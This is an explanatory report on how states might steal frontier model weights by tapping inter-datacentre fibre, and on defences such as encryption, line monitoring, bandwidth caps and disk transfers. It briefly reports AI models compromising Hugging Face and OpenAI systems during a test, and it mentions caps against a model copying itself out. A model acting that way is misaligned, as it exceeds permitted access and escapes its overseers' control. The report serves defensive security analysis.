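| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
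| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Wiretaps score 1 for amateurs and opportunistic professionals. For a standard state operation, wiretaps and eight other routes score 4, while nine of the 38 routes score 5. For a top-priority operation, wiretaps and 19 other routes score 5. A state that could probably tap a line therefore usually has several other options at least as promising.

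Nevo and colleagues write in their summary that about a dozen routes are likely to be feasible only for states, but they count eight in the main text, and nine fit in their table of scores. Wiretaps are not among the nine, because the table gives criminals and insiders a score of 2 for them. They may score 2 because the entry also covers hidden microphones and cameras, which need far fewer resources than a tap on a long-distance cable.

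### What the wiretap score leaves out

The experts who gave the score of 5 had to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 security, and RAND first recommends encryption in transit at SL2. Overhearing a useful password would also count as a success. The score therefore does not mean that a leading state has a better than 80 per cent chance of stealing weights from an encrypted link.

RAND mentions that a wiretap could capture weights in transit, and includes Ethernet cables and the internet backbone among the lines an attacker might tap. But its two historical examples are laser microphones, which the Soviet Union used to listen to conversations as early as 1947, and a flaw in a feature of the video-calling service Zoom. Neither involved a cable, so Ivy Bells and MUSCULAR are closer precedents.

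The examples of physical access are more direct. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into datacentres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Robbers at a datacentre in Chicago overpowered a guard and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND also cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported American data breaches, almost 12 per cent of which had some physical element. These cases show that people attack datacentres in person, though the Chicago robbers may have wanted only the equipment, which was worth thousands of dollars, and not the data.

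The experts' opinions on wiretaps and physical access varied widely. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but agreed much less about states and about routes outside computer security. The wiretap scores for states are therefore rough averages of quite different views.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same method in their study of AI trade secrets, published on 20 July 2026. They list 44 routes, drawing on a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, and say their framework extends the one for weights rather than replacing it. The entry on wiretaps repeats the earlier one without new examples. The workshop's participants were most worried about human intelligence, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation. This worry applies only partly to weights, because an employee can't pass on terabytes of numbers in conversation but can still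 be bribed to copy a file.

The 2024 scores are also becoming outdated. Nevo and colleagues marked seven routes as likely to change very rapidly, including deceiving employees and all five AI-specific attacks, but not wiretaps. If AI has since made hacking and deception easier, while tapping a cable still takes people and equipment on site, tapping has become less attractive by comparison.

### Leaks, thefts and copied outputs up to late 2026

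RAND counted two leaks of leading models. Both involved people who had received a copy legitimately, so neither required anyone to intercept a transfer. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and in March 2023 the weights appeared on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

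The best-known insider case concerns technology other than weights. In February 2025 the US Justice Department published an expanded indictment of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer. It alleges that he uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a technology company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the case as an example of the risk from former employees.

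Outsiders have repeatedly broken into companies that now build or supply frontier AI. RAND cites press reports that hackers who broke into Google, in an attack disclosed in 2010, had been able to alter its source code, and that a loosely organised group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. At least some members of Lapsus$ were teenagers. These break-ins show that an attacker can reach a large technology company's source code without tapping its cables. Source code is much smaller than a model's weights, however, so they do not prove that the same intruders could have taken terabytes unnoticed.

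In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test, according to CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually covers passwords, keys and access tokens. Such access could be a step towards stealing weights, though it is not itself theft of weights.

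The largest known campaigns against frontier models have copied their answers, not their weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that six AI companies based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The result imitates the original but has different weights. Because the original's weights never leave the developer's machines, encrypting or monitoring the links between datacentres would not affect distillation.

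Researchers have also recovered a single layer of some OpenAI models' actual weights, a small part of the whole, through the ordinary customer interface. RAND treats this as a separate route called model extraction. The experts' views on whether anyone could recover a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

Distillation also gives reason to be cautious about the scores. In 2024 RAND gave it only a 2 for standard state operations and a 3 for top-priority ones, but two years later the agencies described six companies doing it at scale. Either the experts underestimated it or it became much easier. The wiretap scores could also be too high or too low.

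### Why a tap is an unlikely first choice

An attacker who bribes an employee or breaks into the right server may get weights that are ready to use, whereas a tap on a properly encrypted link yields ciphertext. Tapping also requires people near the cable or help from a carrier, and the attacker has to wait for a full transfer and risks arrest or a diplomatic row if somebody finds the device. A company that wants a competitive model can get part of the way there by distillation, which requires no access to the cable.

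The cost of a tap is a weaker objection for states that already have the infrastructure. RAND points out that one more operation costs them much less than building the whole capability did. For GCHQ, recording one more customer's traffic on a link it was already copying for Tempora would have cost little. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A company is in a worse position if its own government's intelligence services use their domestic powers to get the weights.

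Encryption is a stronger objection to tapping than cost. If the encryption is sound and the attacker doesn't have the key, the captured traffic is useless unless a future quantum computer can decrypt it, and by then most models will have lost their commercial value.

### A tap combined with a stolen key

A state can combine several routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that the routes on their list are individual techniques, and that a real campaign typically chains several from different categories. The Soviet Union did this when it recorded the US Navy's radio traffic and bought the keys from Walker.

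There is more recent evidence that attackers can steal important keys from well-defended companies. In the 2023 Storm-0558 attack, hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key and used it to get into the email accounts of dozens of organisations. Microsoft used that key to prove identity, not to encrypt a link between datacentres, but it had strong reasons to protect it.

The obvious rejoinder is that an intruder who can reach the keys can probably reach the weights as well, and so has no need of a tap. This is often true. But a 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, while the illustrative model used earlier occupies 2 terabytes:

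2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 32 = 62.5 billion.

The model is 62.5 billion times as large as the key, and even 1,000 keys would fill only 32 kilobytes. A developer that limits and monitors how much data leaves its servers might stop an intruder from taking the weights but miss the theft of a key. A tap outside the building would then supply the encrypted weights, which the thief could decrypt with the key. RAND similarly says that attacks that pick up faint signals from electronic equipment are too slow to extract a whole model but could extract the key that decrypts it.

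Whether the combination is worth the trouble depends on how well the developer guards its exits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has a 60 per cent chance of recording a complete transfer and a 30 per cent chance of obtaining the key. If the two are independent, the chance of getting the weights is

0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent.

Suppose the attacker also has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into the servers that hold the weights, and a 90 per cent chance of then getting the data out. This direct route would succeed 27 per cent of the time, and the tap would be the worse choice. If strict limits on outgoing data cut the chance of getting the data out to 20 per cent, the direct route would succeed only 6 per cent of the time, and the tap would be three times as likely to succeed. A tap is therefore most plausible against a developer that has secured its servers well but its keys less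 well.

Short-lived keys make it harder to combine a tap with stolen keys. RAND includes encryption keys among the credentials an attacker might misuse, and gives states a 5 for exploiting credentials left exposed. But a key that two link encryptors create and soon erase is not exposed in that sense.

### Does the lack of known cases matter?

Nobody has publicly documented a theft of weights by cable tap, but the public would probably not hear of one. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The taps that have been exposed are also a biased sample, as the Cold War cases showed.

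A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has already stolen weights this way, and that the public would have learned of such a theft one time in ten. After hearing of no case, that person should lower the estimate only to

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9.1 per cent.

The public would notice perhaps nine in ten leaks onto the open internet, so the same silence would lower the estimate for such a leak from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

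The silence is not evidence that such a theft has happened, either. A state that bribed an engineer or broke into a server would be just as reluctant to announce it as one that tapped a link. Leaks and distillation dominate the public record partly because they are easy to see. Somebody posts a leaked model where anyone can download it, and distillation leaves millions of questions in the developer's logs. The record is therefore a poor basis for ranking a tap against other covert routes. The main reasons to think a tap less likely than a bribe or a break-in are its cost and the fact that it yields ciphertext.

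## Is encryption enough, or must the line be watched as well?

A tap is most dangerous when the thief also has the encryption key, and encryption alone doesn't reveal that someone is recording the line. Security specialists draw different conclusions from this. Some encrypt everything and assume that the fibre is already tapped. The US government guards the cable only where it carries unencrypted data. A draft standard for frontier developers calls for both encryption and guarded cables around the machines that hold the weights, and for moving large transfers between sites on encrypted disks.

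### Assuming that the line is already tapped

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 25 September, recommends zero trust for AI datacentres. Under this design principle, no user, device or network is trusted merely because of its location. The draft lists training across several datacentres as a separate threat, because attackers can intercept traffic on the connections or insert themselves in the middle. For a fibre, zero trust means encrypting as though somebody were always listening, much as Google has done on its long-distance lines since MUSCULAR.

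Guo and Tomlinson propose no measures for monitoring the line. They cover only the computing environment and leave buildings and physical infrastructure to a separate project, so the omission does not mean they judged monitoring useless.

Encryption works equally well on a company's own cable, a leased one or one whose history nobody knows, and it needs no guards and raises no false alarms. But if it is the only protection, the security of the weights depends entirely on the keys and the machines that use them.

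Engineers have therefore begun extending the principle to the machines. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. NVIDIA describes a design for running frontier models without exposing the weights to the host machine, in which the decryption key stays locked until a signed record of the machine's software shows that nobody has altered it. Irregular, a security company, published a white paper with Anthropic on the same technology. If a developer encrypts the weights for a particular set of chips before sending them, somebody who has tapped the line and stolen the link encryptor's key still gets only ciphertext.

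*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Its "secure weight module", still only a proposal, is a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation on them and communicate with the outside world only through a very narrow channel.

### Guarding the cable instead of encrypting the data

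The US government has long allowed classified data to travel without encryption if the cable runs in hardened or alarmed conduit, an arrangement called a protected distribution system. The rules for building one are in *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), issued by CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for US national security systems. Both methods are still allowed. STIG Viewer's *Classified Transmission* (2026), a copy of a military security checklist dated June 2026, requires classified data to travel either over a system authorised by the director of NSA or through a protected distribution system.

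The rules rely more on detection than prevention, on the assumption that a determined intruder could get into the conduit. Inspectors must check its whole length for tampering, up to four times a day for top secret data. If daily inspection is impractical, the owner can fit an alarm, which must sound in an office staffed around the clock. Security staff must reach the spot within 15 minutes. The owner also needs a written procedure that covers whether to stop transmitting. After any tampering, nobody should use the line until specialists have assessed it. If that isn't practical, its users should be warned and should use it as little as possible.

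CNSS also asks that the line be measured when it is new, where equipment and expertise are available, and that later inspectors compare their readings with this baseline.

These rules would be very hard to apply to a cable between cities. A buried conduit has to run through property that the government or its contractor owns or leases. Suppose that a guard can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. In 15 minutes the guard covers 15 kilometres, so one guard post can protect 30 kilometres of cable, 15 in each direction. A line of 1,000 kilometres would need

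1,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 34 guard posts.

Where the owner can't control access, CNSS requires approved encryption and doesn't accept protected conduit as a substitute. Even where the owner can control access, it prefers encryption for connecting separate sites. For a long line across other people's land, the American rules for classified data therefore call for encryption, as zero trust does. Protected conduit is for short runs inside a building or across a guarded campus.

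### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants both encryption and monitoring. Its technical track of about 100 people includes engineers from frontier developers and datacentre companies, as well as government specialists. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published version 0.1, the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse it. Developers are not obliged to follow the draft, which covers only measures that take years to prepare.

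Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, isolated groups of machines called Weight Enclaves would hold the most valuable models. Each enclave would be in a single facility. The wider network could extend to other datacentres and offices over encrypted links, but enclaves could not connect directly to each other.

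Data on each link between facilities would pass through at least two encryptors in series, made by different companies. The second encrypts the output of the first, and two matching devices at the far end remove the layers in reverse order. An eavesdropper who has broken into one company's product would still have to break into the other's. Thiergart and colleagues take this design from the NSA's "Rule of Two" to guard against flaws in a single supplier's hardware, software or handling of keys. A second encryptor from another company would have protected Juniper's customers.

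The benefit depends on how separate the two devices really are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through both with probability

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent.

Now suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance that one bribed administrator, or one break-in, exposes the keys to both. The total rises to

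0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 4 per cent.

Most of the remaining risk then comes from the people and systems the two devices share. The draft addresses part of this by requiring two authorised people for sensitive operations, especially those involving the models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

Both encryptors would need validation to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. Validation is useful but limited, since an accredited laboratory had also tested Juniper's product. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers they have in mind. The NSA certifies stronger devices, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

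The draft would require all network traffic from a Weight Enclave to run in a protected distribution system as soon as it leaves the secure area, even if the developer has already encrypted it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the usual American rules for classified facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic.

On a campus, the extra conduit is a sensible precaution. It gives the developer a chance to notice an intruder who is using a stolen key, and the distances are short enough for guards to respond. The draft is less clear about longer lines. Its overview recommends protected conduit for "nearby connections", while the detailed rule covers all enclave traffic leaving the secure area and gives no maximum distance. A developer could not meet the existing conduit rules along a public road from Wisconsin to Georgia.

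Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance connections can be secured against states at all, "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series". For now, they would keep large transfers of weights off such connections.

### Bandwidth limits and disks

Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave would cap the rate at which data can leave. If a hacker got inside, or a model tried to copy itself out, the weights could escape only very slowly, even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure, so the numbers here are invented. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the illustrative 2-terabyte model would take

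2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

With a cap of 10 kilobytes per second, copying the weights out would take more than six years. The cap would still allow roughly 2,500 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token. The method works because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. If that changes, other controls are needed, according to the draft. A developer can reduce the outgoing data further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarising results before sending them.

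Like RAND's limits on outgoing data, the cap does not stop a tap from copying an authorised transfer, because the hardware measures how much data leaves and cannot detect who receives it. If the developer raised the cap for an hour to send a new model to another site, a tap would record the whole transfer.

The draft closes this gap by applying the cap to planned transfers too. Anything over the cap must travel on encrypted disks, with physical safeguards that the draft does not specify. No full copy of the weights then crosses the line for a tap to record.

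Disks can carry a great deal. Ten disks of 30 terabytes each, driven for 12 hours, deliver

2,400,000 gigabits ÷ 43,200 seconds ≈ 56 gigabits per second,

which is eleven times the top speed in Google's four-region training experiment. The trouble is the wait. In reinforcement learning, new weights may go out every few minutes, and a van can't keep up with that. Sending only the differences would not solve the problem either. At 10 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte set of differences would take three and a half days, and the draft forbids a direct network connection between enclaves anyway.

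Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules. As a speculative example of what could still work, they suggest a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange results once a day by disk. Google and Microsoft have built their largest training systems around fast connections between datacentres, so developers have a stronger commercial reason to resist this part of the draft than any other.

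Disks have risks too, since a courier can lose one, sell one or let somebody copy it on the way. The developer would notice a missing disk, whereas it might not notice a tap, but a copied disk might arrive on time and look untouched. Disks therefore need encryption as much as links do, with the key travelling separately.

### RAND's datacentre for running models

A developer that only wants to run a finished model can avoid most of these difficulties. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings designed only for that job, to SL5. The design strictly separates the system's parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A simple optical diode has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can come back along the same fibre. Engineers would use formal methods for the most sensitive components,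 proving mathematically that each design meets its specification.

Such a datacentre helps with the problem of tapped lines because it has no reason to send its weights anywhere. It receives questions and returns answers, neither of which contains the model. The weights do have to be delivered once, but a finished model can be sent on disk without slowing training.

RAND says that proven technology is good enough to build one today. The SL5 Task Force has a later target, 2028 or 2029, but it also wants to protect research and training, where staff constantly change code and move data. RAND's design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so the idea is not yet proven in practice.

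### What an alarm would change in four cases

These positions differ mainly on how much monitoring can achieve. An alarm is useful only if the developer can act on it, which depends on the state of the encryption and when the alarm comes.

| Case | Alarm before the transfer | Alarm during the transfer | Alarm after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link is unencrypted | The developer can prevent the theft | It can save whatever it has not yet sent | It can protect only later versions |
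| The encryption is sound | It can check its keys and staff | The same | The same |
| The thief has a key or controls an encryptor | It can prevent the theft by changing the key or the device | It can save the rest | It learns of a theft that encryption would have hidden |
| The thief stores ciphertext for later | It can strengthen the encryption or use disks | It can save the rest | It can destroy any keys the thief might still steal |

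**An unencrypted link.** Monitoring matters most here, and it is still a poor substitute for encryption. An alarm before the transfer lets the developer wait and inspect the line. During the transfer there is very little time. At 800 gigabits per second, 2 terabytes take 20 seconds, whereas the American conduit rules allow guards 15 minutes to arrive, or

900 ÷ 20 = 45 complete copies.

Even at 5 gigabits per second, more than a quarter of the model would have crossed the link by then, so an alarm would have to stop the transfer automatically. If software waited for one second of suspicious readings before cutting the connection, the thief would get 5 per cent of the model on the fast line. False alarms would not matter much, because restarting a 20-second transfer takes little time. But this works only if the alarm sounds when the transfer starts, and a tap that has been in place for weeks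 produces no new disturbance then.

If the alarm comes after the theft, the developer cannot get the model back, but can still encrypt the next version, warn the authorities and prepare for somebody to misuse the stolen one.

If the encryption is sound, the thief gets only ciphertext, whether or not an alarm sounds. The alarm still has some value, because tapping an encrypted line takes effort, and a state that does it may already have a key or expect to get one. A developer that finds a tap should therefore look for a bribed administrator or an altered encryptor, even if it has no other sign of trouble. It need not halt transfers at every alarm. If each alarm halted transfers for a day, the 20 false alarms a year in the earlier example would stop them for nearly three weeks a year, to protect data that a thief could not read anyway.

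The case for watching an encrypted line rests mostly on the possibility that a thief has stolen the key or compromised the encryptor. The link appears to work normally and the integrity checks succeed, but the thief can read everything. A change in the light may be the only sign. If the change appears before the transfer, the developer can replace a stolen key, but it also has to find out how the thief got it, or the new key may be stolen too. If the encryptor is at fault, a new key generated by the same device may be as predictable as the old one. The developer would have to replace the device or send the weights by another route until it had inspected both ends.

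Two encryptors in series help even without an alarm. They also give an alarm more time to be useful, because a thief who has defeated one may still be working on the other.

An alarm after the transfer cannot undo the loss, but it is much better than no alarm. Without one, the developer would keep sending new versions over the same line and might assume for years that no other state had its model.

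An attacker who taps the line could store the ciphertext and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. An early alarm would let the developer switch to a post-quantum key exchange or move the weights on disks, but post-quantum encryption adds so little overhead that the developer has no good reason to wait for an alarm before using it.

An alarm can be useful even if it comes late. If the session keys were sent encrypted under a long-lived key, as in a common MACsec set-up, a developer that learned of the tap a month later could replace that key and destroy every copy before anybody stole one. The thief would then have to break the cipher to read the recorded traffic. If the devices already create and erase fresh keys for every session, there is no key left to destroy, and the developer learns only which models somebody might be able to read one day.

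### How much is monitoring worth once a link is encrypted?

A rough calculation shows why reasonable people disagree. Suppose that the chance of a tap is 1 per cent a year, that a stolen model costs the developer $1 billion, and that monitoring finds half of all taps before a full transfer. On an unencrypted link, monitoring would save an average of

0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $5 million a year.

If the link is encrypted and the thief has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the encryption, the figure falls to $250,000. A single acoustic sensing instrument can cost that much, and the developer would also have to pay people to investigate its alarms. On these numbers, the developer would do better to spend the money on protecting its keys.

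But 5 per cent is probably too low for states, which would be more likely to tap an encrypted line if they had already stolen a key or corrupted a device. If half of all tappers were in that position, monitoring would save $2.5 million a year. These inputs are guesses, but the calculation suggests that monitoring is worth more to a developer that expects attacks from states than to one mainly worried about criminals, who rarely have both a tap and a key.

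It also favours cheap monitoring, using the power and polarisation readings that network equipment already takes. A developer that sends only a few full copies a year could check the line against its baseline before each one and accept a delay of a few minutes. Checking before every transfer would be impractical for reinforcement learning, with its 144 updates a day, but continuous readings from the receivers could cover those.

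### What laws and company frameworks say

No major law requires a developer to watch its fibre. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives the most specific guidance on transfers. It lists encrypting unreleased weights during transport and storage, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys held in a dedicated security chip. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goals. The code also recommends restricting access to datacentres and regularly inspecting them for unauthorised people or devices, but these inspections don't cover the cables between datacentres.

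California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. It leaves the methods to them and does not mention encryption in transit or line monitoring. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that found a tap on its fibre would therefore often have no duty under this law to tell anybody. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. It has no rule specifically about fibre either.

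The developers' published commitments are mostly about access to the weights. When Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it announced limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access. It said the standard did not cover the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, ties its recommended security to RAND's levels, which include encryption in transit from the second level up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists broad types of control, such as access management and layered defences. None of these commitments includes monitoring the fibre between datacentres for taps.

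This silence is weak evidence about what the companies do, because a developer that had installed detectors on its lines would have good reason to keep them secret. But customers and regulators can't rely on a protection that nobody has promised, and the published frameworks give them no way to check whether it exists.

### Taps that inspectors would install

Some researchers want to add taps to datacentres so that governments can check whether others are keeping to any agreement to limit certain uses of AI. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes devices that record the traffic passing between a datacentre and the outside world. He estimates that they would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the datacentre's price.

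The device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short value that changes completely if the data changes and from which nobody can work out the original. The operator would keep the data rather than give it to the inspectors. Later, an inspector could pick a hash at random and ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also relies on random checks of records that the operator can no longer change.

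If such a device made one 32-byte hash for every megabyte, a 2-terabyte transfer would produce

2,000,000 × 32 bytes = 64 megabytes,

far too little to reconstruct the model. The danger is a device that sends out more than it should. Cankaya lists the leakage of weights through the taps' outputs among the risks. His remedy is for the operator to put its own passive splitter on each device's output, so that it can see every bit that goes to the inspectors. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, develop this into a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. It would also remove signals that somebody might hide in the timing of the data or in the addressing information attached to it.

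Each of these devices copies the developer's traffic, which gives eavesdroppers another target that the developer must protect. Placing the device outside the link encryptors reduces the exposure because it then handles only ciphertext, but the operator would later have to show inspectors that the ciphertext matched the activity it had declared.

The proposals also fit poorly with training across several sites. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a reader asked whether the scheme would mean forbidding such training. The reply was that this is a tricky case, because the bandwidth is enormous and the links between datacentres would be hard to secure. If inspectors installed splitters on those links, the developer would have to measure each line again, because an authorised splitter takes light out of the fibre just as a hostile one does.
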